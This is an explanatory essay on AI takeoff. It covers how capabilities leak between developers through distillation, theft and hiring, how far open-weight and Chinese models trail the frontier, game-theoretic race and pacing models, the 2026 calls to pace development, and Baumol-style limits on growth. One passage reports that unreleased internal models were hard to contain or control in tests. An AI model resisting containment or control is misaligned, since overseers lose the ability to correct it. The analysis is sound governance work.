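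When innovations make further innovation easier, the leader's advantage grows much faster if measured in innovations, as Kokotajlo expects, but it may not if measured in time. Suppose everyone starts with 1,000 innovations and the rates in the table, and each rate then rises in proportion to the innovations available. After two years the leader is 238 innovations ahead of the second project, compared with 48 if the rates had stayed constant. But the second project is also faster, so it needs only six days to cover the gap of 238, whereas at constant rates it would need thirteen days to cover the gap of 48. In this version of the model, the leader's advantage in time keeps growing only if it can innovate at least as fast as everyone who publishes combined, given the same innovations to build on.

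That revives part of the objection, although the leader only has to advance faster than the researchers who publish. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition, backed by huge investments or government funding. If most of the best researchers worked for such companies, public knowledge would grow slowly and the leader could stay ahead of it much more easily.

Rivals could respond by joining forces and denying the leader access to their technology. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive advantage. That is true in the model, but it matters a great deal whether the winner is one company or an alliance that must answer to forty governments.

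### Leaks and money

The toy model leaves out how hoarded innovations escape. Kokotajlo says this can happen through leaks, spies, or selling or using a technology in a way that makes it easy to copy. His argument also requires that leaks, spying, and the pressure to make money not speed up 10 to 100 times along with research. He thinks leaks won't speed up that much because people and institutions will still be much the same, though he says he is not particularly confident.

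Stolen knowledge can take years to turn into a weapon. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. But a bomb also requires factories and scarce materials, which a spy cannot carry home. A trained AI model is a set of files, so someone who stole them and had enough chips could run the model almost at once. They would not know how to train its successor, though, so they would fall behind again unless they kept stealing or learned quickly from what they had.

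Britain's failure to keep its early industrial machinery at home suggests that a leading AI developer would struggle to hoard its technology. Kokotajlo recalls that Britain passed laws to stop the technology leaving, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise anyway. He replies that whole economies leak far more than AI projects do, and that Britain would have had to keep the secret for more than thirty years. Both points are reasonable, but a modern AI company also leaks much more easily than a wartime weapons programme, since it sells to the public and its staff can resign and join a competitor. Kokotajlo's answer about coalitions further weakens his reply, because if progress depends on a few talented people, a rival can learn a lot by hiring one of them.

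The premise about money has held up less well. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought a leading project could live on investors' or government money for about five years. He could point to DeepMind, which had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company. Developers now rely increasingly on customers' money. If AI made the whole economy grow very fast, a project with no revenue would also fall behind rivals that reinvested theirs, unless its backers' funds grew just as fast, as a government's could if it taxed the growth.

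A company can sell access to its AI without revealing the weights or the training method. Customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive the answers. The developer can therefore earn money from its innovations while keeping them secret. This strengthens Kokotajlo's argument, since he imagined that a developer hoarding its innovations would lose money for years. However, rivals can also buy access, which weakens this protection.

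In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader begins a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months. He compares a six-month lead to one of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, as he assumes elsewhere, it would be equivalent to 5 to 50 years. By his thirty-year standard, six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

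### How AI capabilities get out

Publishing a model's weights is the most complete form of sharing. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that open weights help people collaborate and adapt models to their needs, but also let them remove the safeguards. Open weights do not necessarily reveal the training data or methods behind the model, so a rival may still have to work out how to make a better one.

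Even if a developer keeps its model's weights private, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities through *distillation*. The rival sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than discovering how to produce such good answers from scratch. Distillation works best for abilities that show up in the answers, and it doesn't reveal how the developer trained the original. The developer can limit it by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation and export controls on chips among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

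People who change jobs bring knowledge of how the work is done, which a model's outputs do not contain. A researcher who has trained a large model knows which approaches failed, and this can save a new employer months of expensive experiments. Contracts can forbid researchers from taking documents, but they will still remember what didn't work. This knowledge goes out of date, however, and it is less useful to a company that lacks the chips to apply it.

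Published research spreads widely because everyone gets it at the same time. The transformer spread this way after researchers at Google described it in a 2017 paper. Rivals also learn from a paper that something is possible, which may keep them from giving up too early. Developers are now more careful about what they publish. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, for example, it withheld information, as a hoarding project in Kokotajlo's model would.

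Theft is the only channel that could transfer a developer's best model all at once without the developer's consent. A thief might take weights, training code or records of experiments. The weights give immediate access to the model's abilities, while the code and records are more useful for building the next model. Theft is also the hardest channel to measure, because successful thieves and embarrassed victims both have good reason to keep quiet.

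A developer can close some of these channels more easily than others. It can stop publishing immediately. It can stop distillation by withdrawing the model, but then it loses the revenue from that model. It cannot stop its employees from leaving, at least in a free country.

### How far behind the followers are

If capabilities spread easily between developers, followers should stay close to the frontier, and by most measurements they do. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index. The gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The two comparisons overlap because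 many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

Open-weight models vary a lot in how far they trail proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already reached. At the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, although Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world and isn't constrained by export controls. Access to chips and money isn't enough to put a developer at the front.

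The gap is wider on some skills than on the general index. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor. Followers may look closer on general benchmarks because they tune their models to well-known tests, or because distillation copies some skills better than others, but we can't tell which from these figures.

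Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap in scores rather than the time it takes to catch up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) estimates that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. This is hard to compare with a lag in months, because a 6 percent gap is about six months if the leader's score rises by 1 percent a month, but only two if it rises by 3 percent. By November Ahmed was warning that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, so the narrowing may not have lasted.

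These measurements also give a rough test of Kokotajlo's premise about leaks. If copying sped up as much as research did, the lag in months would shrink as AI progress accelerated. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were three months behind, and its 2026 estimate was four. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly since October 2025. The lag therefore grew a little while frontier progress was speeding up. This supports Kokotajlo only weakly, because a one-month change in an average of a few models could easily be noise, and export controls or a crackdown on distillation could have slowed followers even if ideas were spreading faster.

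Even a constant lag gets more serious as progress speeds up. If the leader improves twice as fast, being four months behind means missing as much progress as being eight months behind did before. By Kokotajlo's thirty-year standard, a four-month lag would become decisive if progress were about 90 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, and a seven-month lag would at about 50 times. Nothing in the measurements suggests that AI has already given anyone such an advantage. A leader seven months ahead of China might also be only weeks ahead of another American company, and that rival would be enough to deny it a decisive lead.

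### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these comparisons use models that people outside the developer can test. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). It said these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios did not say how many months ahead the internal models were. If they were three months ahead, an open-weight model four months behind the best public model would be seven months behind the best internal one. Followers may have unreleased models too, so the true gap between developers could be larger or smaller than the gap between their public models.

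The reports support the case for a local takeoff. Rivals cannot distill a model they cannot use, and they cannot learn from a release what has become possible. The developer can use the model for its own research, so its most valuable innovations feed back into its own work before anyone else sees them. This resembles the period in Kokotajlo's scenario when the leading companies go quiet, although the motive is different. According to Axios, the staff were worried about safety, but the motive for withholding a model does not change how hard it is to copy.

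But two companies reportedly have such models, which counts against the expectation that a single project will leave all others behind. Either the important ideas had already spread between them, or similar people with similar resources found those ideas independently. In both cases Hanson would be right that one developer's discoveries do not stay unique for long, at least among the few richest developers. His argument is weaker for everyone else, because he imagined improvements spreading through a broad market of developers and customers, whereas the most advanced systems belong to a very small group with good reasons not to trade them.

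The secrecy has also been imperfect. Journalists learned that the models existed, and METR's data on Anthropic included unreleased models. Knowing that a model exists is much less useful than knowing how to build it, but it gives rivals and governments a reason to look harder. That matters for Hanson's 2008 reply that a two-year takeoff might give the world a year to respond. Yudkowsky's argument required the project to stay secure for that long, which will be difficult for a company with thousands of employees, outside evaluators and reporters calling its staff.

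The companies also haven't had to give up their revenue to keep their strongest models for internal use. They can sell weaker models, and customers will keep paying as long as nobody offers them anything better. Once a rival does, the leader loses sales each month it holds back, which leaves it less money for the chips it needs to stay ahead.

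## How competition between developers affects speed and safety

A developer that spends six months testing a model loses sales and perhaps its lead, but if the tests prevent a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including rivals that skipped testing. Rivals may therefore all go faster than any of them would choose if it could set one speed for everyone. *Racing* means developing as fast as possible, and *pacing* means deliberately going slower so that safety work can catch up. Economists and philosophers who have modelled this choice mostly agree that competition can make AI more dangerous, but they disagree about whether rivals can stop racing on their own and whether it helps if they know more about each other.

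### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

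Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (This is less odd than it sounds, since a team may know its budget without knowing how hard AI is to build.) If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

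s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases safety, because a team gains little by taking fewer precautions when differences in ability mostly decide the race. With five teams, μ = 2 and maximum enmity, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

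Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability, and finally everyone's. With μ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows how capable any team is. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. If the two are nearly level, it takes almost none.

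Adding teams usually increases the chance of disaster, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner in a large field is unlikely to be weak. This effect dominates if capability matters enough. With μ = 5 and enmity of one half, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

### Knowing where the rival stands

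In that model, the best score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar race between two states. It calls a race *decisive* if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In a less decisive race, the state that is behind still has a reasonable chance of winning.

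They find that information about a rival can raise or lower the danger. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capabilities, but cut safety drastically to win if they learn that they are close. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger, so making capabilities public is safer than letting each state know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues' warning against information depends partly on their assumption that the race is perfectly decisive.

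In the race to build an atomic bomb, the United States did not know how far Germany had got, and Germany was further behind than people feared. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Today's leading AI companies seem to be much closer to each other, so more information about their rivals' progress might make them less careful. But a company that learned its nearest foreign rival was seven months behind might feel able to spend longer on tests.

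Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They find that the more the eventual loser influences safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety is then a public good that each side is tempted to leave to the other. Their model seems closer to AI development, where a developer in second place still trains and runs very powerful systems.

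### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why rival developers go too fast. The first is that they compete for a commercial prize. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to become the market leader, but only by taking that position from another developer. The second is what Gan calls the *hazard externality*. A catastrophe would destroy the value of every developer, but each one counts only its own loss. With three equal developers, each ignores two-thirds of the harm its speed does to the group.

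In the model, takeoff begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Danger rises with capability because more capable systems are riskier both to use and to train. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but spends longer exposed to the danger at that level.

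Gan asks how much safer an extra month would have to make the takeoff before a developer accepted the delay. Let r be the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), N the number of developers (three) and π the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. Gan sets it at 7.5 percent a month, so a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The required reductions in cumulative hazard, which for small risks is roughly the probability of catastrophe, are:

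- Under one rule for all three: r = 0.25 percent
- For a developer in a race: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75 + 7.5 = about 8.3 percent

If a month's delay would reduce the hazard by 2 percent, all three developers would gain by delaying together, but none would delay alone. The 7.5 comes from the contest between them. In the other term, 0.25 represents ordinary impatience and 0.5 represents the hazard externality.

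| | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
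| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took two inputs, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had used its own judgment. He also assumed that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose the value of κ that made them do so. His model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race this fast, and how much a common rule would then change, but not whether they will race this fast. The 69-month result depends on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule allows twelve times as much research, and by Gan's formulas the takeoff lasts about 48 months.

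It is also hard to say how much of the problem is due to the contest, because the answer depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes only 39 percent. The two effects multiply, because a developer that counts only a third of the harm responds three times as strongly to any private reward for speed. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent in the 25 percent scenario.

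The model no longer fits if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because developers would then put more than half their compute into capability research even with no prize for arriving early. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

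His result about the number of developers also depends on the assumption that adding a developer does not by itself add danger when everyone does the same amount of research. If each new developer instead brings its own full share of danger, research per developer can fall as developers are added. Total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one developer to five.

### How much time a slowdown buys

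Suppose a developer puts x percent of its compute into capability research. With Gan's numbers, the takeoff lasts T months, where:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At x = 50 this gives 18 months. Halving the research share means setting x to 25. The square root becomes 1.41 and the bracket is 1.83, so the right-hand side is 3.59, or 2 to the power of 1.84. Multiplying 1.84 by 12 gives 22.1 months, so halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months.

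The delay is short for two reasons. Research in this model has diminishing returns to compute, so half the compute still gives 71 percent of the speed. The developer's chips also double every six months, so if it slows down, it does the rest of its research with more chips. If its stock of chips stayed fixed, the same cut would stretch the takeoff to about 25 months.

Long delays require drastic cuts in the share of chips used for research. At 1 percent, the takeoff lasts about 46 months, and the 69 months under a common rule requires a share so small that research almost stops. But the formula assumes that the developer keeps getting chips whatever it does. If investors are paying for a lead, they might stop once the developer gives it up, which would make the delay longer. The developer would also have more chips for its customers, though, so its revenue might rise. Gan leaves out these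 effects on funding because his developers care only about their position at the end.

When one of the three developers cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, its two rivals also slow down, from 50 percent to 35 percent, because each is already more likely to win with one fewer competitor. But the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three.

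### Can rivals stop by themselves?

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and sticks to it, so nobody can punish a rival for speeding up. A promise to slow down therefore fails, because each developer would gain by breaking it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety improves at a steady rate, which is slower than a firm's full development speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

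Here is an example with invented numbers. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of α = 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at β = 10 percent a year. Safety improves at g = half the speed of racing, and the risk of disaster is the same whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until disaster strikes. If both keep level with safety, profits grow by 5 percent a year and there is no risk. Pacing together pays at least as well as racing together if:

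annual risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β) = 0.5 × 10 percent = 5 percent

(If the risk grows as capabilities get further ahead, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an *effective hazard*, the constant risk that would make racing worth the same.)

Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same point, 5 percent. Below that, a firm can always abandon pacing and earn at least as much as it would if both raced, because its rival can at most match its speed. Above it, a firm that abandons pacing provokes its rival to race as well and ends up worse off than before.

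But racing also remains an equilibrium until the risk exceeds (1 − g) × α, which is 10 percent a year. If a firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up half of its own 20 percent growth and gets no benefit from a slower rival. So the firms race when the risk is below 5 percent and pace when it is above 10 percent. In between, they could do either, because both would be better off pacing but each will race if it expects the other to.

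Pacing also has to start early enough. If safety is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each firm sees its rival's capabilities only when the rival deploys a model, some time after developing it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. The 5 percent condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because in the middle range of risk the delay must also be short enough. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 30 percent a year, the longest delay that pacing survives is between ten and eleven months when the risk is 6 percent a year, and about six years when it is 9 percent. Above 10 percent, pacing survives any delay. The delay matters in practice because developers have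 reportedly kept their strongest models unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside the companies to report on progress before deployment.

Information has the opposite effect in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose their level of safety only once and so can respond to knowledge of a close rival only by cutting corners. When firms have time to respond to each other, the same knowledge lets them catch a rival that cheats, which makes cheating less attractive. Which model is the better guide depends on how fast the takeoff is. If a firm could win the race with a secret sprint of a few weeks, the threat of a later response would not deter it.

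Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In Tan's model the winner gets almost everything, the loser gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe ruins both no matter who causes it. When a player compares deploying its AI now with letting its rival go first, the catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out. A worse catastrophe therefore deters no one and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan thinks smaller disasters would not stop the race either, because the prize would still be there.

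The disagreement is about what happens if one side waits. Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway, so waiting doesn't make anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival may wait too, which can prevent the disaster. Tan's assumption seems most plausible late in a race between enemies who cannot observe each other, and least plausible among companies in one country that share investors, staff and a government.

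Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize with the losers. Tan argues that liability could deter a developer even though no court could collect damages after human extinction, because the developer can't know beforehand whether humanity would survive its failure. Gan's results give some support for sharing the prize. In those results, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 29 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

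### Would publishing everything calm the race?

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that openness makes a race tighter. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose that someone can build an essential safety mechanism only after the rest of the AI works, and that this takes six months. A developer with a year's lead could build it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose that lead to a less careful competitor. A developer with too small a lead would also fall behind if it used a safety measure that made its AI run a hundred times slower. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that would go ahead without safeguards.

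Gan finds the opposite in an ideal case where every developer publishes every finding immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so being faster doesn't improve anyone's odds of winning the prize. The hazard externality also disappears. With three developers, each one's research contributes a third of the shared progress and a third of the shared danger, so each developer weighs the two in the same proportion as it would under a common rule. Developers then voluntarily choose the same near-halt as under that rule.

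Both results can be right because they describe different kinds of openness. The danger arises when rivals are close together and can still gain by pulling ahead. Bostrom's developers share most of their work, but one can still win by adding a final insight of its own, whereas Gan's can't withhold anything. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Bostrom adds that copying an idea takes time, so its inventor has a temporary monopoly even when the idea is shared openly. Today's open-weight models are released months late, so they are much more like Bostrom's case.

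Even if developers published all their ideas, they might still compete to buy the most chips. Gan leaves this out by assuming that every developer has the same amount of compute. He also assumes that the prize stays the same size, but Bostrom points out that companies may invest less in research if they can't profit from their own ideas. That would also slow AI down, though by making research less profitable rather than by making developers more careful.

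Sharing only safety research avoids some of these problems, and Bostrom thinks it is probably beneficial. But in Gan's model, racing developers respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancels about 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also reward investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer but has diminishing returns.

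An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. As a result, the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits. The same incentive to gain at rivals' expense makes Gan's developers race, but the agencies gain by being safer.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety training. The training helps every agency, but the provider must bargain with each one over the price and gets only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum standard raises this investment. A very strict standard could reduce profits so much that businesses adopt AI more slowly or the provider leaves the market.

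Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, for which the market rewards safety least. Customers can punish a company for accidents that they notice and can trace to it. But if a developer reduces the chance of a worldwide catastrophe from 6 percent to 5, its customers can't see the difference, and its rivals' customers benefit just as much. The two kinds of safety may overlap somewhat, since training a model to follow instructions reliably could prevent both small accidents and large ones. But a model can satisfy customers very well and still be dangerous in situations they never see.

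### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI which automates AI research could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed. The number of signatures later reached 1,386. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

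In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards and governance could handle. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement on something so critical, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

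Some critics thought the companies were acting in their own interest. Fudenberg and Koh cite the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow as warning that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Others, including the economist Tyler Cowen, have argued that if one side slows down, a rival will press ahead. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China dismissed the idea of a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", and some experts questioned whether it was sound.

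The race models suggest that a company could sincerely want a common rule while racing as hard as it can without one. They also show why critics are suspicious. Gan's common rule maximizes the developers' combined value and doesn't count any loss to consumers from waiting longer for better AI. Incumbents could also use his model to argue that keeping competitors out is safer, since in it, going from three developers to two reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. One way to judge a proposal is to check whether it limits the research of the companies that support it or mainly raises costs for newcomers.

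If Fudenberg and Koh's middle range describes the real situation, public statements alone could do some good. Firms in that range race because they expect each other to, and several chief executives calling for restraint at once might change those expectations. But a company that planned to race could make the same statement, since it would also like its rivals to believe that everyone was slowing down. The statements would be more convincing if outsiders could check how much compute each company was using for research.

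Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each developer can still choose its own speed. In his model, the audits can help only if they increase safety effort or make it more productive. If every developer raised the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The drop would be no larger because developers would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, using chips that had served customers. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent. Turning the Accord into law would make the controls compulsory but would still let developers choose their own speed.

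Gan's comparison doesn't test the audits themselves, which might catch a dangerous model in ways his equations leave out. A common rule on speed would also have problems. Competitors that agree to limit their research may break competition law, although Gan thinks the law could distinguish an agreement on the pace of research from one on prices or output. Someone would also have to check compliance, because a developer that secretly sped up while the others kept to the rule would improve its odds of winning the prize.

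## Why slow tasks limit economic growth

Even if competition drives developers to build extremely capable AI, the economy might grow only a little faster, because their customers also depend on tasks that AI may not speed up. A builder with free, perfect design software still has to pour concrete, wait for planning permission and find buyers. If none of that speeds up, the builder won't finish many more houses.

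Tasks like these are *complementary*, which means that doing more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Take an economy with two equally weighted tasks, a and b, whose output is their harmonic mean:

output = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

If a and b both start at 1, output is 1. If AI makes task a ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. At a hundred times, output is 1.98, and infinite productivity at a would only double it, to 2. The same arithmetic applies to a job that takes an hour of design and then an hour of building. If design became instant, a team could finish twice as many jobs a day, and only faster building could raise that further.

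The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can stand in for another. In this example it is 0.5. Slow tasks cap output whenever σ is below 1, but if σ is 1 or higher, infinite productivity at one task is enough for infinite output.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with rapid productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones, including many services, grow. This pattern, known as *Baumol's cost disease*, is partly due to wages. When factories become more productive they can pay more, so hospitals have to raise wages to keep their nurses, even if each nurse still looks after the same number of patients. Care gets more expensive while factory goods get cheaper, and because people still need care, it takes up a larger share of spending.

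When task a becomes ten times as productive in the two-task economy, its share of spending also falls, from 50 percent to 9 percent. A further 10 percent improvement in task a then adds only 0.8 percent to output, compared with 4.8 percent at the start. The economy therefore gains less from further improvement in a task as AI gets better at it.

Computers have followed this pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. His slides for a talk on the same material show that computing's share of American value added has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent since the mid-1980s, because prices fell about as fast as use grew.

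The longer historical record is also evidence against a quick acceleration. Taylor (2026), in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Perhaps growth stayed steady because no single technology can speed up a whole economy, or perhaps it would have slowed without each new one. But none of these technologies could do every task a human can, so the record is better evidence about partial automation than about complete automation.

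### Automation and the conditions for a singularity

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that is at least 200 years old. They start from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which machines take over tasks from people one by one. If technology improves at a rate g and machines earn a share α of income, income per person grows in the long run at:

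g ÷ (1 − α)

With g at 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent when a third of income goes to the owners of machines, 3 percent when two-thirds does, and 10 percent when nine-tenths does. More automation should therefore mean faster growth and a larger share of income for those owners. But automation continued through most of the twentieth century without either happening.

Zeira's model sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 1. Aghion and colleagues instead make tasks complementary (σ below 1), which produces Baumol's effect. Machines take over more tasks, but people spend less on each task that machines do cheaply. These two forces can cancel out, so growth and the machines' share of income both stay steady even when automation is nearly complete.

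A *singularity* in this literature is growth without limit in a finite time. The clearest route to one is for AI to fully automate the production of both goods and ideas. If machines do all the work of making goods, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and growth keeps rising as the machines improve. If they also do all the research, more output funds more research, which produces better machines. Unless the growing difficulty of finding new ideas offsets this feedback, output in the equations becomes infinite on a definite date. The equations must therefore stop holding before then, like the earlier equation for AI software. One essential research step that only people can do may be enough to prevent the singularity.

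Market structure affects whether companies pay people to do research. A company hires researchers because it expects to profit from their inventions until a rival produces something better. If AI makes it easier for rivals to take that business, the company earns less from each invention and has less reason to hire researchers. Competition is usually good for growth, but Aghion and colleagues show that if research still needs people, AI could slow growth or even end it in this way.

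### Weak links

Some economists call complementary tasks *weak links*. The idea owes its other name, the O-ring theory, to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs:

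new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American output. They take cognitive work, the kind a person could do remotely on a computer, to be a third. The formula gives these multiples of present output:

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
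| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

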